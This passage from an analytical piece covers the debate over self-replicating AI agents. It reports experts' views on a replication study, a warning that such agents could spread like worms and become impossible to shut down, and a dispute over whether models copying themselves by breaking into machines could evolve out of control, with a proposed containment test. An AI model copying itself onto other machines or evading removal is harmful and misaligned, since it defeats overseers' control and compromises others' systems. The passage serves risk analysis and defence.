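Experts also disagree about how soon a lasting population could appear. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's replication study, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried because a worm that can improvise and needs no central service might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario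 was reasonable to consider but said nobody yet knew how likely it was.

The disagreement about escalation is largely about evolution. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that today's AI systems are domesticated, not feral, and that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close they are to evolving out of control. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that models can already copy themselves by breaking into other machines, but accepts that this ability did not itself evolve. It also argues for acting on the worst plausible outcome. That may be a sensible rule for regulation, but it does not give a growth rate for estimating yearly costs.

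Copying alone doesn't show that a population will get better at surviving. The evidence would be stronger if agents descended from the survivors of one clean-up lasted longer in the next while running on the same model. Defenders could test this on an isolated network by repeatedly removing the agents they detect and letting the rest copy themselves.
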